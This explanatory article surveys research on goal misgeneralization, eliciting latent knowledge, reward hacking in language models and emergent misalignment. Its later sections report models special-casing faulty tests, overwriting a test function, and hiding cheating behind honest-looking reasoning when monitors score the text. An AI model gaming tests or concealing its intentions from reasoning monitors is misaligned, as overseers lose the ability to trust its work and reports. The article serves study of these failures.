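Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. One likely explanation is that the network loses the decisive detail while processing the picture, which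 makes two different pictures indistinguishable in the later reasoning, as in the example with actions A and B.

These figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Models also shared many failures on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger visual test. The eight models tested before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 16% of the test's 2,876 questions on each of three runs, and the same 62% of its counting questions. Shared failures suggest a common limitation, but it may come from similar gaps in the models' training rather than from networks that cannot do the task.

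There is good evidence that training explains some visual weaknesses. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards left the frequency of perception errors almost unchanged. A possible reason, which Ye, Jiang and colleagues found in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), is that much of the usual training does not require the model to look at the images. They trained some models on questions about images without showing them the images. When tested with images, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still improved nearly four fifths as much as one trained with images, and a 3-billion-parameter model improved about half as much.

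Ye and colleagues then built scenes in which the model had to find an unnamed target in the image to answer correctly. They trained it with standard GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The larger model's accuracy at finding the target rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, on scenes more crowded than any in its training. The model could therefore learn to look more carefully without a new reward or a larger network. When they added a caption that revealed the answer to each training question, the gain fell by nearly two thirds, even though the images and the reward stayed the same.

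## Learning a goal that only matched the reward in training

When Ye and colleagues added captions that revealed the answers, their model could earn the same reward by searching the picture or by reading the caption. In training, a policy can often earn full reward by following a rule its designers didn't intend, and the difference appears only in situations where the intended rule would lead to a different action.

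When two rules earn the same reward in training, chance and the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a particular network and training algorithm to learn some rules more easily than others.

When the unintended rule leads the agent to competently pursue a different goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was a different kind of failure, because it misjudged positions but its play was still aimed at winning.

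### A coin that was always in the same place

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided monsters and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

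Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal like this when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent signs of progress.

An agent that is not seeking the coin still often gets it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. They think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and traps. DeepMind's replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, supports this, because its agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less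 often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and raising the percentage reduced the misses further. DeepMind trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth, and that agent could collect coins anywhere in a level.

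Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. These agents still relied partly on location unless the region was quite large.

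In another maze, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not favored either object, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the goal. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still collected all of them before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

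### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward in a new setting. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is a record of what the policy did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

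The first sum covers the goals $R$ that an agent might pursue. The second covers "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to each observation. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

The researchers tested this on artificial routes across a grid. Routes that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for routes that wandered at random unless they met a memorized path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

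DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralisation applies to any learning system, not just those trained with reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in a new setting must be consistent with some unintended goal and inconsistent with the intended one. The model must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in that setting. DeepMind judges this by whether people could quickly tune the model to achieve it.

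This capability requirement is the main difference between the definitions. A CoinRun agent whose input leaves out the coin might run competently to the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, but DeepMind would call it a failure of capability, because the agent could not find a coin it could not see. The distinction is useful in practice because training on more varied levels would not help such an agent.

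### Partners, monsters and trees

DeepMind's experiments, also from 2022, are early demonstrations in simple environments. The agent that followed a misleading partner between coloured spheres is one of the few cases that researchers did not design to show goal misgeneralization. During training, the helpful partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. A training term separate from the reward also taught the agent to predict where the partner was. With a misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though the recent rewards in its input showed that the route was wrong.

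This agent may not meet DeepMind's own definition. The paper lists the agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, but to succeed with a misleading partner, the agent would also have had to find the right order by trial and error.

In Monster Gridworld, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, then tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

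The 25-step agent collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but fewer than the agents trained on longer episodes. The learned goal can therefore lie between the intended one and the most mistaken alternative.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stopped learning, so training and testing were not separate. It earned a point for each tree it chopped, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

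At first the agent was so bad at chopping that learning to chop faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and then received almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to regrow on empty land, neither the trees nor the agent's rewards recovered. By getting better at chopping, the agent had changed its situation, so a goal that had worked throughout its past experience stopped working.

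### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The early experiments showed that an agent could learn an unintended goal, but they gave no general way to predict which one. Brown and Young looked for one in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained many of them on a different object. They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The full study covered 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals.

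Training did not reward consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used each agent's choices on some pairs of objects to give every object a score. For agents trained without a second object in the maze, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are, not how well its training history predicts them.

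Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour instead when it went to the yellow gem, so assuming that either feature generally dominates would be unwise.

To predict choices from training history, Brown and Young built a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. After training on one goal, starting from no preferences, the predicted value of another object is approximately

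$$V(x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{x^{T}SS^{T}g}{g^{T}SS^{T}g}$$

Here $g$ lists the features of the training goal and $x$ those of the other object. The matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The number $\tau$, which is unrelated to the trajectories above, sets how strongly the agent ends up preferring its training goal. The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for this network, so objects that resemble the goal more gain more value.

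Suppose the network learns shape four times as strongly as colour, and training raises the value of the goal, a red cross, to 5. The cross shape is then worth 4 and red is worth 1. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross, worth 4, to a red ring, worth 1.

If the agent then trains on the blue cross, the blue cross's value has to rise by only 1. This increase divides in the same proportions, adding 0.8 to the cross shape and 0.2 to blue. Blue would have gained a full point if the agent had started with no preferences. Red keeps its value of 1, so the old red cross is now worth 5.8, more than the new goal. Brown and Young observed both patterns in their agents, which kept preferences from the first stage and learned less about a new feature when it was paired with a familiar one.

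They fitted a single model with 57 parameters to all the agents. Even when fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried did. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

This is good evidence that training history can predict goals in a simple setting. But the study used one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and it trained each agent only once. The relevant features of these mazes were also known in advance, whereas someone trying to predict a language model's goals would first have to work out which features matter.

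### Varied training and minimax regret

The successful remedies in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld added situations in which the intended and unintended goals led to different rewards. These situations are easy to add when researchers already know the unintended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to find such situations automatically.

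They first proved that ordinary training can fail when few situations distinguish the two goals. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses no reward in the other mazes, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can end with this agent. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible.

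Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze $e$ and what the policy achieves there:

$$G(\pi;e)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';e)-V(\pi;e)$$

$V$ is the policy's average reward in that maze. Minimax-regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, while an adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so those rare mazes become common in training.

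They proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum by this measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof is short when the agent can see the whole maze. A perfect policy would then have zero regret in every maze, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one.

In their experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled mazes went to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of Keys and Chests, but about 1% when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. These figures suggest that the 2% that worked so well in CoinRun would not be enough in every task. Every regret-based method they tested succeeded in the corner task when 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

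The best method could make random changes to mazes and was given the highest possible reward for each. It performed well in all three tasks at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%. Outside small artificial tasks, the highest possible reward is usually unknown. When the researchers used the best reward seen so far instead, the method did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests, where agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance in the mazes that mattered.

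If no training maze distinguishes the goals, the adversary must be able to create one that does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a method could succeed from this starting point if its random changes could separate the cheese from the corner. They also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes the adversary finds.

Another approach is to identify several goals that fit the training rewards and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their algorithm produced two possible goals, corresponding to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. A person chose between two pictures representing these goals, and the agent trained further on the chosen one. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of both goals,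 with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how well it works elsewhere.

### When evaluators cannot judge the deciding cases

More varied training requires someone to assign correct rewards in the situations that distinguish the goals. This may be impossible if the designers want an AI system to tell them things they cannot check. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly in such cases.

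*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. After training, the model has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. One policy reports whether the model believes the code is correct, and another predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers throughout training but different answers on the code with subtle bugs.

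In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved that training may produce the policy that predicts the evaluator's judgement, under these premises:

- The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator's guesses are always right in the training situations.
- The evaluator would be wrong in at least some other possible situation.
- The training procedure is indifferent between models that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

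The proof relies on both policies performing optimally in training. By the last premise, the procedure could produce either one. More correct labels of the same kind would not change this, because both policies would match them too.

The theorem also uses simplified ideas of belief and honesty. It defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. It assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. An advanced system might divide up the world quite differently from people, and Friedl and colleagues note that honesty would then be hard even to define.

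The result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. The premise about indifference is the most open to doubt, since real networks and algorithms favour some rules over others. If reporting beliefs is easier to learn than predicting a human's mistakes, training might usually produce an honest model. But developers would need evidence of that bias, and correct answers in training do not provide it. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the network's internal activity instead of its answers alone.

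If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern, every model that performs optimally predicts the evaluator's judgement, because honest answers would sometimes lose reward. Correcting those mistakes removes the incentive to reproduce them, but answering honestly and predicting the evaluator's judgement then both earn full reward.

Minimax-regret training would not solve this problem by itself. An adversary might find code that the engineer misjudges, but the engineer would then reward the wrong answer.

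### Distribution shift and the word "goal"

The DeepMind researchers consider goal misgeneralization one kind of distribution shift, the familiar problem that models often do badly when conditions differ from those in training. The remedies are similar to those for other kinds. Classifiers that recognize wolves by the snow in the background make much the same mistake as an agent that goes to the end of the level instead of the coin.

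A separate name for this failure is useful because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that acts incompetently. DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent lost points by skilfully following a misleading partner, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes calling an agent's performance detrimental only when the outcome is worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin is useless but harmless, while the agent with the misleading partner does harm. Low reward alone does not capture this difference. Even without distribution shift between training and testing, a correct reward can reinforce something unintended and lead to failure.

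A more serious objection is that observers read goals into behaviour. The CoinRun agent may run right because it has learned to move right, to reach the wall or to press certain buttons. Langosco and colleagues tested the first two possibilities by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The same experiment makes it harder to say that the agent has a single goal. One part of its network chose the moves, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The agent then moved away from the wall despite these high estimates.

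Both definitions avoid some of this difficulty because they concern only behaviour. DeepMind's explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. In this limited sense, a goal is a useful summary if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations. Brown and Young's scores predict this reasonably well, but they do not explain why an agent prefers one object to another. The experiments so far give little support for stronger claims, such as that an agent plans how to achieve its unintended goal.

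### Evidence from language models

Clean examples in language models are scarce, and DeepMind's clearest one did not involve reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example conversations about simple sums with two unknown quantities. In each, the computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when a new sum had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?"

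DeepMind also discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned simply to give informative answers, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people comparing its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they would have disagreed with one another.

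Another attempt by the DeepMind researchers was less successful. They suspected that a language model that summarized news might learn that summaries should state facts about the world, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. They later recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts, but that it behaved oddly in general and did not seem to be competently pursuing a wrong goal.

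*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent example that does involve reinforcement learning, in which language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every training question, but the models learned to choose by position. The effect extended to kinds of questions not in the training data. This meets the main conditions for goal misgeneralization, although always choosing A is a simple goal that takes little skill to pursue.

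The example also depended on an obvious flaw that the researchers had deliberately put in the training data. It shows that a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the agent and the coin.

Most of the game-playing examples were deliberate too. The DeepMind researchers had to adjust Monster Gridworld before it worked as intended, because their first agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields. They acknowledge that their designed examples reveal little about how common the problem is. As a better measure, they suggest changing features that stayed fixed throughout training, one at a time, and counting how often the model then pursues the wrong goal.

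## Correct answers reinforced together with bad reasoning

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. If a language model makes this mistake in training, a checker that compares only final answers gives it full reward, and the update makes the mistake more likely. The fault is already present in the rewarded output, whereas a goal that diverges from the reward only in new situations is hard to see during training.

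### How the reward for an answer reaches the reasoning

Models usually write out their reasoning $c$ before their answer $a$. The probability of the whole output is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning, so each sample's contribution to the policy gradient has two parts:

$$(R(a)-b)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c|q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|q,c)\big]$$

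The reward depends only on the answer, but training applies it to both the reasoning and the answer. A right answer therefore makes all the reasoning before it more likely, including mistakes, irrelevant remarks and plans that the model considered and dropped.

Over many samples, some of this cancels out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $p$ be the share of samples with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. In large groups, the average advantages are

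$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 30% of samples are sound, and the chances of a right answer are 90% and 20%. An unsound solution that gets lucky has an advantage of +1.20, exactly the same as a sound solution with the right answer. But most unsound solutions fail, so their average is −0.43, while the average for sound ones is +1.00.

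This depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. If a model remembers the answer to a problem but can't derive it, giving the remembered answer may succeed more often than trying to derive it, and training then favours recall. If the model answers correctly equally often whatever it writes beforehand, both averages are zero and the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning sound.

### Right answers from unsound mathematics

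Both exceptions seem to occur in practice. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward. The most common fault (34 cases) was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In 21 cases the model made what they call a miracle step, a jump to the correct result with no valid derivation. On one problem about pairs of functions, it tried two wrong pairs, suddenly wrote down the right one, and gave it as the solution after checking only $n=1$.

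To find out where these jumps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model give 64 candidate answers to each problem without any reasoning. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. The researchers think the model had memorized some answers from its pretraining text. The probe doesn't prove this, but blind guessing is an unlikely explanation because these were competition problems with a wide range of possible answers.

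They call the behaviour reward hacking, which is right only if the designers wanted sound derivations as well as right answers.

Unsound solutions also complicate the dispute over whether base models can solve more problems than their trained versions. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and a second language model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had ruled out luck for nearly all the grade-school problems they checked, but luck and memory may matter more on competition problems.

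Sound reasoning on the page may still have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its final answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

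$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures the difference between the model's probability of giving its answer before reasoning and after. A score of zero means the two probabilities are the same. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better, so the reasoning had apparently contributed little. This is the case in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so Wen and colleagues' theorem gives little reassurance about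 tasks a model can do without written reasoning.

### Honest code that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model cheat more by training it only on examples in which it had not cheated. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems in which one test case was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass this test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

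Azarbal and colleagues followed three steps:

1. They sampled solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions to each problem and kept one honest solution, chosen at random. This gave 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these examples, reasoning included, with the system prompt removed.

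The model then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems from the same collection. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same honest examples made the model cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the kept examples. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model recognized the faulty test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program. But of ten examples drawn at random, the researchers considered seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

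Reinforcing responses that end honestly could still increase cheating, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model cheats only after reasoning about how to pass the tests. If training raises the frequency of this reasoning from 10% to 50% and lowers the chance that it leads to cheating from 40% to 20%, the overall cheating rate rises from 4% to 10%. But if the model had started out reasoning this way 90% of the time and cheating in 80% of those cases, the same end point would be a drop from 72% to 10%.

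Azarbal and colleagues also trained several other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples, and the results fit this pattern. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had begun at high rates. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. These results from other models also help to rule out subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a related model's text even though nothing in the text expresses it. That effect mostly disappears between different base models, but it may still have added to the result for GPT-4o-mini, which learned from its own text.

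### How far the experiment reaches

This was supervised training on selected samples, and full reinforcement learning would probably have gone differently. The researchers threw the cheating solutions away, whereas reinforcement learning would have scored them below average and made the reasoning that led to them less likely. If thinking about the tests ended in cheating more often than other reasoning did, Wen and colleagues' argument implies that it would have become rarer. The prompt change also matters, because GPT-4o-mini would have written less about passing tests without the instruction to do so. The examples therefore contained far more of this reasoning than the model would have sampled by itself.

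Azarbal and colleagues write that their procedure is "almost certainly not" the reason deployed models cheat. They tested it only on this family of programming tasks, including a multiple-choice version.

One objection from readers of the post was that the language model judging the solutions might have missed some cheating. The researchers had read many of the examples and removed two or three that the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in the multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked between an honest and a cheating program.

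Another reader suspected that the filter may have removed the problems that invite cheating, leaving examples in which the model talks about cheating mainly where it was impractical. Drawing ten solutions per problem makes this selection effect less of a concern. Even if the model cheated on a problem 80% of the time, ten independent tries would include at least one honest solution about 89% of the time.

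The post also claims that the training and test sets came from the same distribution. A commenter pointed out that this is true of the problems but not of the solutions, because the researchers filtered out cheating in training but not in testing. The post reports that training on honest examples without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheats. This comparison is somewhat misleading because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so it partly taught the model to cheat when told to.

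The most useful missing experiment is training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the programs themselves would have to contain some hidden trace of the tendency. Commenters expected the effect to mostly disappear, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. Anthropic has found related evidence that reasoning or discussion can be enough to change behavior. Further training on documents that described reward hacking, but contained no demonstrations of it, changed how often models did it.

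### Whether reward becomes the model's aim

Alex Turner suggested the experiment because of an argument in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that policy gradient methods use reward to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations its network was using to process rubbish and bins at that moment. Training doesn't automatically create a desire for reward, though people often describe a trained agent as trying to maximize its reward.

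On this view, agents with other aims can earn just as much reward in training as agents that want reward, so selecting for high reward does not single out the agents that want it. Turner therefore advised designers to think about which computations each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximize.

The writer Gwern disagreed, replying that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, as the question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records. The dispute is partly about words. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase average reward, but the resulting policy need not choose actions in order to get reward.

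Turner has also revised one of the essay's arguments, which assumed that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward and so could not have reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

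Turner counted the cheating result as a success for the essay's way of thinking. A commenter, Oliver Daniels, objected that researchers had discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons before 2022, under names such as goal misgeneralization. But the CoinRun agent, an example of goal misgeneralization, earned its reward by running to the end of the level, whereas thinking about faulty tests did not help GPT-4o-mini write an honest program. Training strengthened that thinking anyway because it was in the same output as the program.

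The experiment shows that training on a written line of reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. This is narrower than the essay's claim, which is about computations inside the network. The easiest way to make the same words more likely could be to strengthen a different computation from the one that originally produced them.

### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

The effect can also be useful. Azarbal and collaborators later developed recontextualization, a change to reinforcement learning in which the model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour. Developers then pair those outputs with a more tolerant prompt and update the policy on the new pairs. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions leave room for misbehaviour. The original experiment had done the reverse, by taking reasoning that a bad instruction had produced and teaching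 it as the response to a neutral one.

Both versions leave the reward unchanged but create a mismatch between sampling and training, because the model might rarely have produced those outputs under the second prompt.

A related method, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. If the model then cheats, it is following the prompt, so the update is less likely to make it more dishonest in general. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Anthropic found that this prevented wider misbehaviour even when the model learned to cheat. In *Steering RL Training*, where a small model could earn reward by overwriting the function that tested its code, the benefit was modest and varied between runs.

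These methods could also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three interventions against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The interventions reduced or eliminated emergent misalignment on the usual tests, but it could return when the context contained certain triggers.

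### Wider effects of harmless rewards

Emergent misalignment is relevant to correct rewards because the training examples need not be harmful. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) found that training several models to express unpopular tastes could produce this misalignment, and that the unpopularity was the cause. *Reinforcement learning amplifies emergent misalignment from harmless rewards* (Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) extended this work to reinforcement learning, with an aesthetic preference as one of the rewards. A more accurate judge of taste would not solve this problem, since the misbehaviour appears on questions unrelated to taste.

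Earlier reinforcement learning experiments used rewards that were deliberately wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* describes models that became more broadly misaligned after graders rewarded inaccurate answers in one narrow field. The paper suggests that training probably drew on something the models had already learned, because a single number per answer carries much less information than a written example.

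It is uncertain how often any of this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping training early removed it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for the length of the replies, the apparently rapid recovery that others had reported largely disappeared. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to cheat frequently through reinforcement learning without becoming broadly misaligned.

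### Should developers score the reasoning?

One remedy is to reward good reasoning as well as right answers, which works well in mathematics. Mang and colleagues trained a model to grade whole solutions against a list of criteria written for each problem. Using its grades as the reward cut miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Yu and colleagues instead added their two measures to the outcome reward, which made the model's reasoning more important to its answers and easier to follow, with no loss of accuracy. Training on a small number of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning also helped.

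The danger is that an evaluator can score only what the model writes. Suppose the reward is

$$R(a)+\lambda S(c)$$

where $S$ is a score for the reasoning and $\lambda$ is its weight. A model that plans to cheat can raise $S$ by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. Both changes earn the same reward if the cheating itself goes undetected. After the second, anyone who reads the reasoning to look for cheating has lost their evidence. Some safety researchers call training against such a monitor "the forbidden technique" for this reason.

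Some evidence suggests that the concern is realistic. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs learned to exploit flaws in the monitor meant to prevent cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models trained with a KL penalty could cheat while their reasoning described an honest solution. One possible explanation is that the penalty adds up over every token, so changing a long passage of reasoning incurs a larger penalty than changing the few lines of code that do the cheating. The model would then keep the honest-sounding reasoning it started with. If so, reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes bad thoughts.

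The risk depends on why the developers care about the reasoning. In mathematics they may want a valid proof, which is just as good if the model found the answer some other way, so scoring the proof more accurately helps. When they read the reasoning to learn whether a model intends to cheat, the text matters only as evidence of that intention, and rewarding innocent-looking text makes it less reliable evidence. Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance offers partial protection because it rewards reasoning that affects the answer. But an answer can depend heavily on the written steps even when the text omits the reason for choosing them.

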